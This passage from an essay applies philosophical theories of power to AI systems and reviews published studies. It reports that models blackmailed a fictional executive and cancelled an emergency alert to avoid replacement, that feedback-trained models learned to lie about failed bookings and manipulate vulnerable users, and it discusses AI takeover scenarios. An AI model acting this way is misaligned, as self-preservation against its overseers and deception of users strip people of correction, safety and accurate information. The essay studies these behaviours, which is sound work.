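The political philosopher Philip Pettit uses a different test, which is whether people can control the power that others have over them. He says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person subjected to it has no control over it. If the basketball players can complain to the club or leave the team, they have some control over what the coach does to them. Similarly, an employee with a contract, a union and other job offers has more control than one with none of these, even if both have the same employer.

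Pettit holds that an agent can dominate someone without ever interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a slaver who chooses to leave the people he has enslaved alone. They are still unfree, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit's own example is a horse whose rider lets it wander where it pleases but keeps it bridled.

Dahl's definition, which concerns what A *can* get B to do, covers unused power. Dahl has power over Jones even if he never makes his threat, because making it would raise the chance of Jones reading the book to 0.99. But his measure gives the same result whether or not Jones could appeal to the dean, whereas for Pettit the right of appeal matters a great deal.

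The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's account to argue that even a benevolent superintelligence would be bad for us. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, such machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a kindly treated pet still depends on its owner's whims. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his reasoning as a series of premises:

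1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in our choices, and would therefore dominate us.
4. So we should not want one to exist.

Sparrow argues that it would not be enough for a friendly system to ask people what they wanted and then do it. Citizens who can't persuade their government can in the end overthrow it, and he doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence.

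In Sparrow's argument, a system dominates people when it is so capable that they could not stop it if it chose to interfere. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this does not rely on misalignment or power-seeking. Bales agrees there is a strong case for expecting this kind of domination if AI systems gain control of crucial military and economic institutions and use that control to acquire wealth, technology and political power. He does not think it is certain, because some systems might set up institutions that limit what the others can do to people.

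Luck objects that, by Sparrow's standard, God would dominate us too, because an all-powerful and perfectly good being could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow it. Sparrow's reasoning would then imply that we should want God not to exist. Luck concludes that anyone who would like God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises. He also notes that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state free of domination.

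A defender of Sparrow could reply that God's goodness is guaranteed, while engineers might be mistaken about a machine's. But anyone who relies on this difference concedes that what matters is how likely the machine is to treat us badly, which is the usual worry about AI safety and not an objection to the machine's power in itself. Sparrow also doubts that a machine that could not want to harm us would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. Sparrow's conclusion would follow only for people who think that being at another's mercy is bad even when there is no chance of mistreatment, and bad enough to outweigh whatever a friendly superintelligence could do for them. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, apparently does not think this, since he has said that we want to be the family pet.

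### A blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments in which AI systems tried to get a fictional person to do something by threatening him. The researchers gave each of 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent at a fictional company, and instructed it to serve American interests. Alex oversaw the company's email and could send messages without approval.

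The model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to replace it later that day with a system that had opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. Other emails suggested that colleagues had already tried to change his mind, that nobody above him was available to overrule him, and that his likely successors agreed with him.

Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Llama 4 Maverick did not use blackmail with this prompt, but it did in 12 percent of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

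The researchers then removed the instruction about American interests and made the replacement a better version with the same goals. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell to about zero. When there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, no model blackmailed him.

In Dahl's terms, the base of the model's power was its knowledge of the affair and its access to email. The means was the threat, and the response it wanted was for Johnson to call off the replacement. The experiment did not measure the amount of its power, *M*. Johnson was fictional and never had to decide whether to give in, so the rates measure how often models tried to coerce him, not how likely they were to succeed. A model could threaten him in 96 percent of runs and still have an *M* near zero if he would have ignored the message or had already told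 his wife.

Anthropic says the setup was artificial in several ways. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They deliberately left the models little choice except blackmail or failure, and they put the important facts close together, which may have made the affair look like something to use. In a separate test, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test, and in 55.1 percent of those in which it stated that it was real. This suggests that it might behave worse outside a test, but Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

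The experiment is good evidence that many models available in 2025 would sometimes threaten a person when they had no other way to achieve their goals or avoid replacement. It is weaker evidence that AI systems seek power over people by default, because Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical means when these were available.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Training one model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also contained reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent. Anthropic warns that training on situations close to the test may not improve behaviour elsewhere, and that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

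The improvement is also limited to one company's models and one kind of scenario. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in simulations with newer models from several developers, such as secretly changing code and helping a user conceal fraud. It also mentions an agent that, outside any test, published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code.

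### Killing people or doing without them

Anthropic also tested a version in which the executive is trapped in a server room with dangerous temperature and oxygen levels, and the model can cancel the automatic alert to emergency services. Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived. It excluded models that cancelled the alert in more than 1 percent of runs when they had no conflict with the executive. Of the ten remaining models, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent and GPT-4.5 in 7 percent.

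Cancelling the alert and blackmailing the executive are both ways to prevent the model's replacement. Blackmail works only if the executive decides to call off the replacement, whereas cancelling the alert can work by leaving him to die in the server room, without getting him to do anything. Cancelling the alert does involve power over the rescuers, because they stay where they are when they would otherwise have come.

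It seems wrong to count the executive's inactivity after death as a response in Dahl's measure, although doing so would make *M* large. If *x* is "the executive does not replace the system", its probability rises to 1 when he dies. Dahl does count some omissions as responses, such as Congress failing to override a veto, but those are omissions by people who could have acted. If a dead man's inactivity were a response, every murderer would have perfect power over his victim from the moment of death. It seems more natural to say that the murderer had power over the victim while he could still make threats, and lost it when he carried them out.

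A system could also harm people without needing them to do anything. Suppose an AI-run company diverts a river to cool its computers, and farmers downstream plant their fields as usual and lose the harvest. Up to that point the farmers have done nothing differently, so the company has not exercised power over them in Dahl's sense. If they later move to the city because of the loss, the move would count under Dahl's definition. But the farmers would mainly complain about losing their water and crops, and these losses are not changes in their behavior.

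In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman connects power over a person with the ability to affect that person's welfare. This notion fits these cases better. On an account of this kind, the model that can cancel the alert has enormous power over the trapped executive, and the company has power over the farmers even before it diverts any water. The editor's assistant may have hardly any power over her, because its advice changes what she does but has little effect on her welfare. This ability is best called power over someone's welfare, to distinguish it from power-over.

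This notion covers benefits as well as harms. Someone who could cure a disease has power over the welfare of everyone who suffers from it. Any large gain in power-to will probably give an AI system power over somebody's welfare in this sense. For example, a system that can divert a river can also irrigate a desert. We therefore can't conclude from a system's having such power whether people should fear it or be grateful for it.

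### Which catastrophes depend on power-over

Bales gives two reasons why an AI system might want power over people as a means to its other goals. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons weaken as the system becomes more capable, because it could eventually do the work better itself and would have little to fear from people. Bales concludes that systems would have reason to seek power over people mainly if their abilities were neither too weak nor too strong, a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. He leaves open whether this range exists, since any system able to control people on a large scale might already be too capable to need them.

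Dahl's notion covers catastrophes in which an AI system still depends on what people do. Engineers might keep its power stations running because it had threatened their families, or soldiers might carry out a coup on orders it had forged. In both cases, people would do something they would not have done without the system. Dahl's questions about the base, means and scope of power would also be useful, because anyone trying to stop the system would want to know what its threats relied on and whom they affected.

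Dahl's notion of power misses a catastrophe in which an AI system kills everyone with an engineered virus. Some people might change their behaviour along the way, by locking their doors or firing at data centres, but the plan would not require anyone to do anything, and afterwards nobody would be left to have power over. Weber's definition does cover this case, because the system would get its way despite any resistance. Defining power as the ability to affect people's welfare covers it too. Dahl's notion also misses much of what would happen if people survived but gradually lost their land, water and energy to machines that had no use for people.

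One would expect these outcomes from systems above Bales's Goldilocks zone, which would have the least reason to give people orders. Showing that a very capable AI system would not want power over people would therefore do little to show that it was safe, because it might kill them as a side effect of something else, without needing them to obey.

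## Agenda control and the shaping of preferences

An AI system that needs people's cooperation could get it without threats. It could leave an option out of a briefing so that nobody thinks of it, or change people's minds so that they want to do what it needs. Political scientists began arguing about these methods in the 1960s, when some concluded that Dahl's way of studying power would miss them.

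### Issues that stay off the table

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven's decisions in three areas (urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations) and worked out who had got proposals adopted and who had blocked them. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered him in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They agreed that people who win open disputes have power. But a researcher who studies only open disputes overlooks how the most powerful people in the city may have helped determine which disputes arise, by strengthening customs and procedures that confine public debate to questions harmless to them. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a professor who privately decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence, perhaps because he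 is afraid of seeming disloyal or expects nobody to back him. The minutes will record neither a proposal nor a defeat, so a researcher who starts from them will find nothing to explain.

Agenda control is deciding which questions or options come up for decision at all. It is harder to study than a vote, since a city council ignores countless matters every year, most of them because nobody cares. Geoffrey Debnam argues in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Somebody exercises covert control, whereas a general bias may benefit people who did nothing to create it.

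Crenson (1971), in *The un-politics of air pollution*, studied why air pollution stayed off the political agenda in some American cities. He compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an ordinance against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary had U.S. Steel, which had founded the city in 1906 and dominated its economy, and a strong party organisation with little to gain from raising the matter. Crenson argues that U.S. Steel delayed the ordinance largely through its presence in the city. It rarely took a side in public. Its executives agreed with campaigners that the air was terrible but did nothing, which left the campaigners without an opponent to fight. Politicians guessed what the company would want and avoided the subject. Using interviews with leaders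 in 51 American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The comparison roughly fits Dahl's formula, since East Chicago stands in for a Gary without a dominant company. But the two cities differed in other ways too, and the party organisation may explain some of the thirteen-year gap. People who depended on a single employer may also have reasonably decided that they preferred jobs to clean air. In that case, the company's position would still have affected what they asked for, but by giving them a reason to stay quiet rather than by keeping their complaint out of politics.

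### Filters and shortlists

Suppose a manager has 200 applicants for a job and asks an AI system for the best five. She interviews all five and makes up her own mind. Someone who studied only her choice among the five would find no sign of the system's influence, although it had already excluded the other 195 applicants.

Dahl's formula can capture this if *w* is the system's act of putting a particular name on the shortlist. Suppose the manager would hire an applicant with a probability of 0.2 if the applicant were on the shortlist, and with a probability of 0 otherwise. The system's power over that appointment is then 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Bachrach and Baratz's criticism therefore applies more to Dahl's method than to his definition. To apply the definition here, a researcher would have to examine the rejected applications, which the manager used the system to avoid reading. The encyclopedia article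 *Nondecision Making* suggests that people can challenge such exclusion by bringing more participants into decisions and improving what they know. The manager, for example, might read 20 randomly chosen rejected applications.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) contains a measured example of such a filter. The study looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read through the conversations themselves. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that looked irrelevant. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated and described the rest, and a language model then summarised groups of similar descriptions. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs, so more than a tenth of the relevant material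 never reached the rating stage. The researchers also noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

How much this matters depends on which conversations the filter misses. Severe cases of the most common problem made up 0.076 percent of the total, or roughly 1,100 conversations. If a filter misses a tenth of such cases at random, the count is slightly low but every pattern still shows up. The count would be just as low if the missed tenth were every case of one pattern, but that pattern would disappear from the results. Someone who knew only the filter's overall accuracy could not tell which had happened.

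Nothing suggests that Haiku's errors favoured anybody. The researchers chose the model, wrote its instructions and checked its work, so they had some control over its influence on them, as Pettit's test requires. The manager with her shortlist usually has less control. Like the navigation app, a filter can have power over people's decisions in Dahl's sense without seeking it.

### Grievances that never form

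The silent professor knew what he wanted to complain about. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argues that power can also prevent people from forming a complaint at all. He distinguishes three dimensions of power.

| Dimension | How A gets its way | What an observer might find |
|---|---|---|
| First | A wins an open dispute | The dispute and its outcome |
| Second | A keeps an issue from coming up | Grievances that people hold but do not raise |
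| Third | A shapes what people want or believe | No grievance at all |

Preference shaping, the third dimension, can make people accept their place because they think it is natural or good for them, or because they cannot imagine an alternative. Lukes calls the resulting conflict latent. The interests of the powerful conflict with the "real interests" of the people under them, who may not know they have such interests. In 1974 he accordingly defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests.

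The main objection is that someone has to say what B's real interests are. If a woman says she is happy to leave politics to her husband, a theorist who calls her a victim of power is claiming to know her interests better than she does. The theory may also be impossible to refute, because it would count protest as evidence of domination and contentment as evidence of more thorough domination.

Lukes originally held that people's real interests are what they would choose if they were relatively free from the other party's power. What they do when control over them loosens can be evidence of those interests. For example, many Indians at the bottom of the caste system converted to religions that rejected caste, which suggests that they had not simply accepted their position. Other cases require only a modest assumption. In discussing Crenson's study, Lukes thinks it reasonable to assume that,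 other things being equal, the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned.

Lukes changed his position in the second edition, in 2005. He now thought he had been wrong to define power by its exercise, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and wrong to require that it harm the people under it. His 1974 definition described domination, which is only one form of power over others. The revised view also covers Allen's basketball coach, whose power over the players need not harm them.

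Lukes also gave up looking for a single correct account of real interests. He says that what counts as an interest depends on what one is trying to explain, and that whoever uses the notion must defend their choice. One researcher might look at people's material circumstances and another at the basic conditions of a decent life. Lukes kept the idea of false consciousness, but he says it requires only that some people have the power to mislead others, for instance through censorship or disinformation, and not that anyone has privileged access to the truth.

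James Scott argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that subordinate people often only pretend to accept their position, and that they complain when their masters can't hear them. Lukes answers that some people pretend while others really do accept it, and that the same person can both accept their position and resent it.

The later replies work better for beliefs than for values. If a company hides evidence that its product causes cancer, outsiders can say that its customers are mistaken without claiming special insight into their lives. Outsiders cannot settle in the same way whether someone should care more about her career than about her parents. AI systems may affect both beliefs and values, and the people who train them have faced much the same difficulty.

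### Two ways to raise a score

Developers train many AI systems partly on human approval. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The system produces a response.
2. A person scores it, or a second model does so after learning to predict people's scores.
3. Training adjusts the system so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

A system can raise its score by serving the person better or by changing what the person wants, believes or notices. The third step uses only the score, so it reinforces both behaviors in the same way.

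In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this mathematically. They start from the Markov decision processes in which Turner and colleagues defined power, but let the reward function change. A person's cognitive state, *θ* (theta), includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the reward function R_θ gives the scores they would award in that state. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world.

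In their example, a man named Bob has an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in an influenced state, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's current state | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives each step as it happens. If it leaves him alone for *H* steps, the total is 10*H*. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, he scores the first step at −100 and each later step at 100, so the total is 100*H* − 200. Influencing Bob therefore produces the higher total whenever *H* is at least 3. Over ten steps, it produces 800 instead of 100, but Bob as he was at the start would have scored those ten steps at −1,000.

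Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions, in which the change is permanent. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average the system could get without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period, because any loss from changing the person's mind is temporary while the gain continues.

Making a system short-sighted would remove this incentive but could create others. Clickbait scores well at first but later reduces the user's trust in the system, so a system that planned only one step ahead would choose it even though a system that planned further ahead would not.

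Choosing another version of Bob as the judge does not solve the problem either. If the judge is Bob at the end, the system has a reason to influence him even over a single step, because the influenced Bob gives the conspiracy theories 100 and an uninfluenced Bob would have given the system 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback may resemble this case, because people judge a response after reading it. If the judge is Bob at the start, the natural Bob is safe, but a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist would remain one, and the system would work to change him back if he ever recovered. Carroll and colleagues examine eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious requires every version of the person to approve of the system's conduct at least as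 much as of its doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

In another example with exactly the same numbers, Diana is lying tired on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and would want the nudge even for times when she is tired. Many people would say that the energetic Diana should decide, but would not give the influenced Bob the same authority. The two cases are mathematically identical, so engineers who want a system to serve a person's real interests face the objection raised against Lukes, because someone has to say which version of the person counts.

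Carroll and colleagues define influence without reference to intention. A system influences someone if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had always done nothing. This applies Dahl's comparison to wants, so it identifies power-over in the broad sense. As with Dahl's comparison, it may be hard to know outside a model what would have happened otherwise. They define a system as having an incentive to influence people when every best policy involves doing so, though a real system might not find a best policy.

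### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other models played the users and judged its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on conversations that had received especially good or bad feedback. They used four settings:

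- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the model tried to book a ticket for the user and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
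- **Politics:** users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The booking case involves agenda control, because a user who wrongly thinks she has a ticket never decides what to do about the failed booking. The advice case involves preference shaping, because the users were undecided and the model led them to the harmful choice. In the politics setting, and often in the therapy setting, the model told people what they already wanted to hear, which may have changed very little.

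The researchers then made most of the therapy users dislike harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training, so a developer who relied on such tests would have seen no warning.

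Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In the booking setting, this could stop the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

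No real person took part, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback so that a model could exploit it. They describe the setup for the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn in training to find and exploit people's weaknesses when the feedback rewards it, but it doesn't show how many real users have those weaknesses. Even a small number would not be fully reassuring, because a 2 percent minority was enough for the model to learn this in the experiment.

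It is harder to say whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. When the researchers let it reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as serving the user's wellbeing, and quite often it planned to deceive the user for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as proof of intent, because such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. They could still show that the model treated susceptible users differently, by comparing its replies to the same user with and without the traits of a susceptible person.

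### Out-persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much AI systems can change the opinions of real people, rather than simulated users like those in Williams and colleagues' study. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

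| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, the researchers let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still kept its lead. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters', it did no better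 than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

These results are better evidence of power-over than Dahl had for his senators, because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random and could separate an AI's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. The studies mostly compare average attitudes, not the probability of an act, so they don't give *M* directly, but like *M* they compare what happens with and without the influence.

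Some theorists would still call this influence, not power. In a second paper, in 1963, Bachrach and Baratz reserved "power" for cases in which B gives way because A threatens a penalty, and "influence" for cases without such a threat. On their usage, a model that blackmails someone is trying to exercise power, while one that persuades has only influence. The distinction matters morally, but it is a poor guide to how much an AI could achieve, because an official might approve a data centre whether a chatbot persuaded her or threatened to expose her.

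Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups. Lukes's third dimension requires more than a change of mind, however, and the study does not establish whether the change was good or bad for the people concerned. Some may have learned something true. But inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. In this respect, participants were more like the editor who trusts her assistant completely than the one who checks its reasons. An AI that can persuade such people of truths could probably mislead them too, which is the power Lukes emphasised in his later work.

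A single conversation does little to shape preferences permanently. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also vanished. People who talk to the same assistant every day might respond differently, but the experiments did not test that.

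The researchers in these experiments assigned the positions and told the models to persuade, so the goal came from the researchers, much as a lobbyist's goal comes from a client. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that control the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. Two rival campaigns might have equal access to the best system and still find that it would make only one side's case. The developer would then be controlling the agenda by limiting the arguments available to other people.

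### Harm without complaint

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which nobody had assigned the assistant a position to defend. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A person can be disempowered in this sense without losing any power to achieve her goals. For example, someone might let an assistant write her comment on a plan to clear a forest, then submit it even though it misstates her view. She could still have written the comment herself.

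The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a person's real values are seldom clear from a single conversation. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could misuse her control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what he understands about his own health, but might never do so. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations, which came from a week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software.

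Some conversations contained evidence that harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In about one in 5,600, users had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the assistant, then regretted it because it did not sound like them. There were no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, which are the hardest to confirm because someone whose values have shifted may have no reason to say so.

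They then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Users who regretted their actions gave fewer positive ratings than average, while conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more. This is close to what Lukes described, since the people with false beliefs had reason to complain but were pleased. His later reply to the objection about real interests also works here. One doesn't need a theory of the good life to say that a man is worse off for falsely believing that his family is spying on him.

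It is less clear that the assistant had power over him. It most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and users often asked it to. An assistant that always agrees with its user may look influential for the same reason as Dahl's chameleon senator. If the man would have become just as convinced on his own, *M* is zero. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the false beliefs grew during the conversation, which suggests that the agreement had some effect. But people can also convince themselves. The study by Sharma and colleagues is good evidence that harmful conversations occur, but because it had no comparison group, it is weak evidence of how much difference the assistant made.

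### When influence is more than a by-product

Russell and Weber make intention or will part of power, while Dahl does not. Lukes took a middle position in 1974, arguing that a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if it doesn't know about the danger, provided it could have found out. Tobacco companies, he argued, did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. By this standard, a developer who trains an assistant on users' ratings without testing whether it manipulates them has power over them and is responsible for using it. Since Williams and colleagues published their results in 2024, developers can no longer say that nobody suspected the problem.

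Lukes's standard fits companies, which have managers who can investigate and interests that the ratings may serve. It is less helpful for deciding whether the AI system itself seeks power, because it is unclear whether the system has intentions or interests. A test to use instead is whether the system would behave the same way if its behaviour stopped having this effect on people. The navigation app would, because it responds to traffic and not to the residents of the quiet street, so its effect on them is a by-product.

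In Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, the model gave harmful encouragement to the users who rewarded it and good advice to the others. Training had reinforced the harmful replies because of how these users responded to them, so the replies were more than a by-product, whatever the model intended. This still falls short of power-seeking, because training rewarded the model for good ratings, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have sought influence over people who could not give them.

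Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts people's judgments during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the model choose the best. It chose harmful replies about as often as random selection would have. Training with that model would therefore probably not have taught Claude to distort people's beliefs or make their decisions for them, but it would not have taught Claude to stop either. Training directly on users' ratings could be worse, because users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude did these things.

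## Whether one party's gain in power is another's loss

An AI system that persuades an official to approve a data centre has exercised power over that official, and once the centre is running, the system may have more power to achieve its goals. Some theorists think the two notions are never really separate. If they are right, an AI system might be unable to gain either kind of power without affecting the power of the people around it.

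### Power-over as a kind of power-to

In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), the political scientist Keith Dowding defines outcome power as an actor's ability to bring about outcomes or help bring them about. He treats social power as one kind of outcome power, the ability to do this by deliberately changing other people's incentives. A factory owner who can fill a Sunday shift by offering double pay has the power to keep the factory running on Sundays, much as she would if she owned robots. Bales likewise treats control over people's labour as a form of power-to, because it makes other things easier to achieve.

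Unlike Pitkin, Pansardi argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* (2011) that power-to also refers to social relations, and that power-to and power-over are aspects of a single concept of social power. For example, a pianist's power to give a concert depends on a piano tuner, a hall and an audience. Morriss replied that this shows how much people depend on one another but does not change the concept of an ability. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) calls their exchange inconclusive.

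Dowding's arrangement is enough for the argument about AI. If other people's actions count as outcomes, then the ability to change those actions is a kind of power-to. Every gain in power-over is therefore a gain in power-to, but the hermit with his axe shows that some gains in power-to are not gains in power-over. So even if every gain in power-over meant a loss for someone else, a party might gain other forms of power-to without anyone losing anything.

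Arash Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) also treats power-to as basic, but it distinguishes power over people from the power to get something done despite their resistance and the power to get it done with their help. Suppose a farmer wants to drain a marsh and some people object. His neighbours may help him dig. He may own a pump strong enough to empty the marsh however much water the objectors pour back. Or he may make the objectors give up by threatening to call in their debts. The pump lets him succeed despite their resistance, but only the threat gives him power over them.

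Power despite resistance is rivalrous whenever it concerns a shared outcome, meaning that one party can gain it only if another loses it or goes without. If the farmer can drain the marsh whatever the objectors do, the objectors can't also have the power to keep it wet whatever he does. This follows logically, even if everyone wants the marsh drained.

### Hobbes's contest and Parsons's bank

Hobbes made this kind of opposition part of his definition of power. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he reasons that one man's power hinders the effects of another's, and concludes that power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If one team in a tug of war can pull with a force of 10 and the other with a force of 7, the stronger team has a power of 3 by this measure. Its power would still be 3 if both teams increased their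 force by 5.

Measuring power relative to others makes sense in a tug of war, but not in cutting firewood, since one hermit's sharper axe doesn't reduce how much wood another can cut. An AI system that improved at designing drugs faster than human chemists did would pull ahead of them without making them any worse at it. They would lose relative power, which would hurt them if they competed with the system for something, such as their jobs, or came into conflict with it.

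The sociologist Talcott Parsons rejected the assumption that a society contains a fixed amount of power, which some people can have only if others do without. In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), he compares power with money. Suppose a bank takes in £100 of deposits and lends out £80. The depositors can still spend their £100, and the borrowers can spend £80 that they didn't have before. Similarly, voters who trust a government let it make commitments they have not approved one by one, which allows it to do things for them that it otherwise couldn't. Such power depends on confidence, and it can collapse as a bank does when all its depositors want their money on the same day.

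Lukes complained in 1974 that accounts like this obscure the fact that people exercise power over other people. Parsons's own comparison suggests another limit. If a depositor and a borrower both want the same house, the extra £80 may raise the price, but it does not produce a second house. People whose abilities grow together, as Parsons says they can, can still compete for anything that only one of them can have.

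### Domination and its victims

Bales says that a form of power has a "dual nature" if, whenever one party gains it, another is disempowered. He prefers this term to "zero-sum". To show that power is zero-sum, one would have to show that the loser loses the same thing the winner gains, and then measure both on a common scale.

He argues that domination has a dual nature, because nobody can dominate without somebody being dominated, but that power-to does not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, while her patients recover and can do more as well.

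Bales sums this up by saying that power-over has a dual nature. His account supports that only for illegitimate power-over, because the honourable coach does not disempower his players. For domination, the claim is true by definition, just as there can be no creditor without a debtor. But we can't infer from this how much the dominated party loses, or whether anything passes from one party to the other. For example, two neighbours might each discover a damaging secret about the other. Each would gain the ability to blackmail the other and become open to blackmail, so each would dominate the other.

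A dual nature would not by itself mean that people lose power, either. Bales notes that AI systems could gain power at the expense of animals, though he thinks people would probably be among the losers if the losses were widespread.

### Sharing a pizza and sharing a switch

Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Given how the others would respond, each friend can ensure that the group orders any pizza, and so each has absolute power.

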